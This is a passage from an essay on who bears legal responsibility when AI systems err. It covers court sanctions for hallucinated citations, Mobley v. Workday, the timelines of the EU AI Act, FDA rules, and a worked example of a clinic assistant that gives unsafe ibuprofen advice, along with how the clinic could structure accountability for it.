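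The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools, but some of it may disappear as he finds more cases. Subtracting these figures from his total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), so he probably added well over a hundred of the older cases months late. The database also leaves out errors that no court noticed. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, it covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged.

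Courts differ on how to divide the blame within a legal team. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware considered a brief that contained AI-generated authorities. Three lawyers had worked on it, including a local counsel, the Delaware lawyer an out-of-state team needs to appear in court there. The local counsel took responsibility for the brief's errors, though he said he had received it at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct but issued $3,000 sanctions against only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

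Like a nurse who has 43 seconds to approve a draft, the local counsel had too little time. That may reduce his penalty, but he still broke the rules. A nurse would be unwise to count on the same leniency, and the managers who set the pace may face no penalty. Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer $2,500 for AI errors in a filing but decided not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Fines of this size probably hurt less than other sanctions. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

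The duty to check doesn't depend on where an error came from. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with a criminal appeal brief that cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer could not explain them and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court struck out the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel without deciding whether AI was involved. Her client lost part of the appeal as a result of the error.

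Sanctions punish the person who failed to check the system's output but may do nothing for the person affected. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search of published judgments that found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a police officer had uploaded interviews with an assault victim's mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a statement that would secure the highest sentence and make the judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice and the police force removed the officer from frontline duty, but the offender's four-year sentence stood.

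### When the vendor shares the blame

Air Canada and the lawyers were using technology in their own work, but *Mobley v. Workday* concerns a company that supplies software to others. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. Every one rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

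US employment law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, explains how this phrase brought Workday into the case. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, where a practice unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, and Lin described the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

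This theory is weakest on control. An agent normally acts under the control of the party it works for, but an employer can't inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise them as they run. Workday could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that agency law requires only a right of control, even if nobody exercises it, and that employers keep this right because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This seems correct as law, though the power to overrule a rejection helps few applicants if recruiters never look at the people the software ranked last. The theory would not cover a company that supplied only a database without scoring.

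In June 2026 Lin went further under California law, rejecting Workday's argument that it could not be liable where the employer was not. She reasoned that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. She also let people outside California sue under the state's law because they alleged that Workday ran the screening from its headquarters there. She dismissed a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the earlier complaints had not included it.

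None of these rulings found that the software was biased. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, and on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that recruiters made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used the disputed features and from nearly 500 that didn't.

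The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people joined the case after employers had turned them down, so their reports would mostly describe rejection wherever they applied. A useful comparison would also include the applicants who got interviews. But Workday's point about scoring matters to anyone designing such a product, because a good log could let them check within seconds whether the software had scored a particular person.

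### Injuries from chatbot advice

Courts have said less about who pays when someone suffers physical harm after talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge let her argue that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether it was.

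These cases are hard to prove because the company usually holds the full conversation, and a court can hardly decide whether an answer caused harm without seeing it. One pending lawsuit against Google concerns a 13-year-old's use of Gemini. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint relies on her school's logs of her searches, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them, and accuses Google of suppressing the rest.

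### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, but most of its duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to apply technical standards, many of which are unfinished.

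The clinic's deadline depends on how far its assistant goes in assessing patients. The list covers systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, including healthcare, and systems that price life or health insurance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It also covers systems that rank emergencies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a chatbot that triggers emergency services in a medical institution without making a clinical assessment. A system that does assess patients may instead be a medical device, which is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. A tool that only sorts messages could therefore face the Act's duties eight months before one that gives medical advice, although medical device law already applies to the advice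 tool.

The table summarises the main duties and how they might apply to the assistant.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Example in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer looks for foreseeable risks, including misuse, and reduces them throughout the product's life | Test whether the assistant asks about missed insulin |
| Logging | The system records events automatically | Save the model version and the passages it used |
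| Human oversight | People can interpret an output, override it and stop the system, and know about automation bias | Show the nurse the evidence and a way to reject the draft |
| Accuracy | The developer achieves a suitable level and states it in the instructions | Publish the error rate for emergencies |
| Deployer's duties | Follow the instructions, assign competent people with authority, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, report serious incidents | Name the nurses in charge and tell the developer about injuries |

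The Act sets no maximum error rate and no minimum time for a review, leaving both to the companies. A clinic could appoint a trained nurse with full authority to reject drafts and still give that nurse 670 of them in a shift. A regulator might decide that this was not real oversight. The clinic would have a better defence if it had measured how many planted errors its nurses catch.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias. This amendment may make it easier for the clinic to compare error rates between groups.

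### The right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives some people a right to know how a system affected a decision about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

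The consumer organisation BEUC supports this right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) because people can't challenge a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. But the right is narrow. AlgoSoc points out that it applies only where EU law provides no other right to an explanation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already provides one for some automated decisions. A patient who follows the clinic assistant's bad advice may have no right under Article 86, because the patient made the decision, not the clinic. If the assistant put the patient at the bottom of the nurses' queue, the case for an explanation would be much stronger.

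It is also unclear when the right begins. The Omnibus postponed the duties in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests the right has applied since August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027. A clinic can avoid this dispute by explaining its decisions to anyone who asks.

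### Rules in the United States

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. For health software, a central question is whether the product is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from that category. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, not analyse medical images or signals, and advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA added that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

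This exclusion does not cover advice to patients. The assistant may qualify if the clinic's nurses read each draft beside the guidance it came from. A nurse who sees only the draft can't review the basis for it, so the design of the review screen matters legally as well as practically. If the assistant sends the same drafts straight to patients and its purpose is to diagnose or treat them, it may be a device. The FDA treats products differently if they only encourage a healthy lifestyle, and it sometimes chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk patient software, but advice about chest pain fits neither description well.

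Several states have their own rules on automated decisions. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services, and gave people a chance to appeal to a human. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then considered a narrower replacement based on notice, explanation and human review that was planned to start in January 2027. A company should confirm which law is in force before designing a product for Colorado.

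### Chatbots that these rules miss

Most general consumer chatbots fall outside both the AI Act's high-risk list and the FDA's device rules, because both depend largely on the purpose the company intends for its product. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and tells users it doesn't diagnose illness will usually avoid both, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. But regulators may also infer a purpose from the company's advertising, which can bring the chatbot under these rules.

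Some of the boundaries are hard to justify by the harm at stake. In the Commission's examples, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers a benefits officer's legal questions about a particular claim. A chatbot that answers the claimant's own questions would probably not be, since no authority uses its answers to decide anything. Yet a claimant who reads that they don't qualify may never apply. The Commission also excludes systems that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay, although a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to afford treatment.

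Since August 2026, the AI Act has required the companies behind these chatbots to tell users they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Data protection, consumer and negligence law also apply. But the companies don't have to show a regulator evidence that a chatbot recognises a heart attack before releasing it to the public, so the product team has to decide how much testing is enough.

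### An accountability structure for the clinic

A clinic can assign the three duties without waiting for the law. It should start by making one senior person responsible for the assistant's results. This person approves new uses, receives the error figures and answers to the board when something goes wrong. A committee can advise them, but if ten people share the responsibility, each can assume that someone else is watching. The person responsible should be a clinician or have one as a deputy, and their pay should not depend on how many messages the assistant handles.

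The owner will often be off duty, so the shift nurse needs the authority to stop the assistant without them. The clinic should protect anyone who stops it in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. Restarting it should require the owner's signature.

An incident report can include details such as the model version and the retrieved passages only if the system saves them for every answer. The system should also save the parts of the patient's record that the model read, the checker's result, any edits and the review log. Staff can't rely on rerunning the question later, because the model may give a different answer. These records contain sensitive medical information, so the clinic needs to limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

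People who did not build the system or approve its answer should review a serious error within a few days. Their report should identify what would have prevented the harm, who will make the change and by when. Concluding that a nurse should have been more careful is seldom enough, because the next nurse will use the same system under the same workload.

Patients need a way to complain to a person, by phone as well as through the portal, and the first reply should not come from the assistant. Whoever hears the complaint needs access to the records and the power to change a decision, move an appointment or recommend compensation. If the patient is still at risk, that person should also be able to reopen the case the same day. People who are affected by a decision but never used the assistant, such as a parent asking about a child's place in the queue, should be able to complain in the same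 way.

Finally, the contract with the developer has to support these duties. Duane Morris advises employers who buy screening tools to review warranties, rights to audit the product, and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses. The clinic also needs the developer to give notice before changing the model, deliver logs within a day of an injury, report faults that other customers find, and supply error rates for each group of patients. An indemnity protects the clinic only if the developer can pay it. If the contract caps the indemnity at one year's fees, the clinic should compare that cap with the cost of a claim from one patient who loses a kidney.

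### One harmful answer

Suppose a patient with kidney disease who takes ramipril asks the assistant about back pain. The assistant tells her she can take ibuprofen for a week. The checker doesn't flag the reply, so no nurse reads it. Eight days later she is in hospital with a serious kidney injury.

The saved records let the review team reconstruct the answer. Her medical record listed the disease and the drug. The search had retrieved a passage on back pain that the clinic withdrew eight months ago because it contained no warning about kidneys. The draft matched the passage, so the checker passed it. The clinic had updated its website but never told the developer, and documents in the developer's index had no expiry dates.

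Either the clinic or the developer could have prevented the error. The clinic's owner should have made someone responsible for reporting withdrawn guidance, and the developer should have built an index that stops using a document nobody has confirmed as current. The patient did not contribute to the error, because the clinic already had all the relevant facts. The clinic should tell her plainly that the assistant used withdrawn guidance and did not account for her kidney disease, and should compensate her for the harm. Whether it can recover some of that money depends on whether the contract makes the developer responsible for keeping the index current.

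She may not be the only one. If three replies a day used the passage over 240 days, 720 replies contain the same advice. If one in ten went to someone with kidney disease or a drug that interacts with ibuprofen, the clinic has 72 patients to contact, and some may still be taking the tablets. If the clinic had kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, it would have lost about 180 of the replies and could not have traced 18 of those patients.

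Without records, the clinic would be as unable as the Nebraska lawyer to explain where the error came from. It might well blame hallucination and buy a better model, which could have repeated the withdrawn advice just as accurately.

### Can terms of use shift the responsibility?

The portal's terms of use might tell patients to consult a professional before acting on any answer. There is a serious case for considering such terms when deciding who is responsible. A developer can't foresee every question, and the user often knows things that the product doesn't. Someone who asks a free chatbot for general information hasn't paid for professional advice. If companies were liable for every reply despite a clear warning, they might stop answering health questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

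In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court gave some weight to OpenAI's warnings to users about errors. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist was able to check the claim and did so. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of the warnings and because the journalist had not believed the answer.

Most patients can't verify the assistant's answers, because they ask about things they don't know. A warning to verify everything also contradicts the product's purpose if the clinic invites people to use the assistant instead of phoning. Terms of use can't bind a child, a job applicant or anyone else who never agreed to them. Many people who do agree have not read them, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce hidden terms. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a dispute over automatic renewals, a US federal judge refused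 to send customers' claims to arbitration because the notice on Grok's sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous. In the UK, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

A warning should shift responsibility to the user only when it names a specific risk and the user can act on it. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is not enough. "I can't see medicines from other hospitals, so tell me if you take any" is specific enough to act on. If a patient reads that and deliberately hides a prescription, some of the responsibility is theirs.

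### Would strict liability make products safer?

Under the negligence rule that decided Moffatt's case, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The EU has moved part of the way towards strict liability with a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not have helped Moffatt recover a fare.

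Supporters of strict liability argue that whoever profits from a product should pay for its accidents. It also rewards precautions that a court would never think to demand. The developer knows far more than any judge about what its index could do. If it has to pay for every injury from withdrawn guidance, it has a reason to add expiry dates before anyone is hurt. A patient also would not have to prove what a company's engineers should have known, which is expensive and sometimes impossible.

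Opponents of strict liability argue that a company would pay for all of the harm its system causes but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a company earns nothing extra when its free chatbot sends someone to hospital in time. Strict liability would also give companies a stronger reason to make their systems refuse difficult questions.

At the clinic, the strength of this objection depends on how much harm the wrong drafts cause. The assistant cuts the nurses' work from 833 hours a day to about 44, including the time to rewrite the 126 wrong drafts they catch. At $60 an hour, the clinic saves about $47,300 a day before paying for the product. The 74 wrong drafts that still reach patients would cancel this saving only if they caused more than about $640 of harm each, on average. If they do, the assistant probably does more harm than its savings justify, and strict liability should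 discourage its use.

Suppose a company's free chatbot gives 10,000 similar answers, makes the same 74 errors and earns one cent per answer from advertising. The company's revenue is $100, so it would lose money if the average error caused more than $1.35 of harm. It would probably withdraw the chatbot, even if users gained far more from the right answers than they lost from the wrong ones.

This suggests strict liability for products sold for a specific high-stakes use, whose price can cover the harm, and negligence for free general chatbots. The distinction would need careful enforcement, because a company could escape the stricter rule by describing a medical product as a general one. The meaning of "defective" would also remain in dispute. A developer could argue that every language model makes some mistakes and that people should expect one wrong answer in a thousand. A court would then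 have to decide how many errors a safe product can make, which it could do only if the company had measured them.
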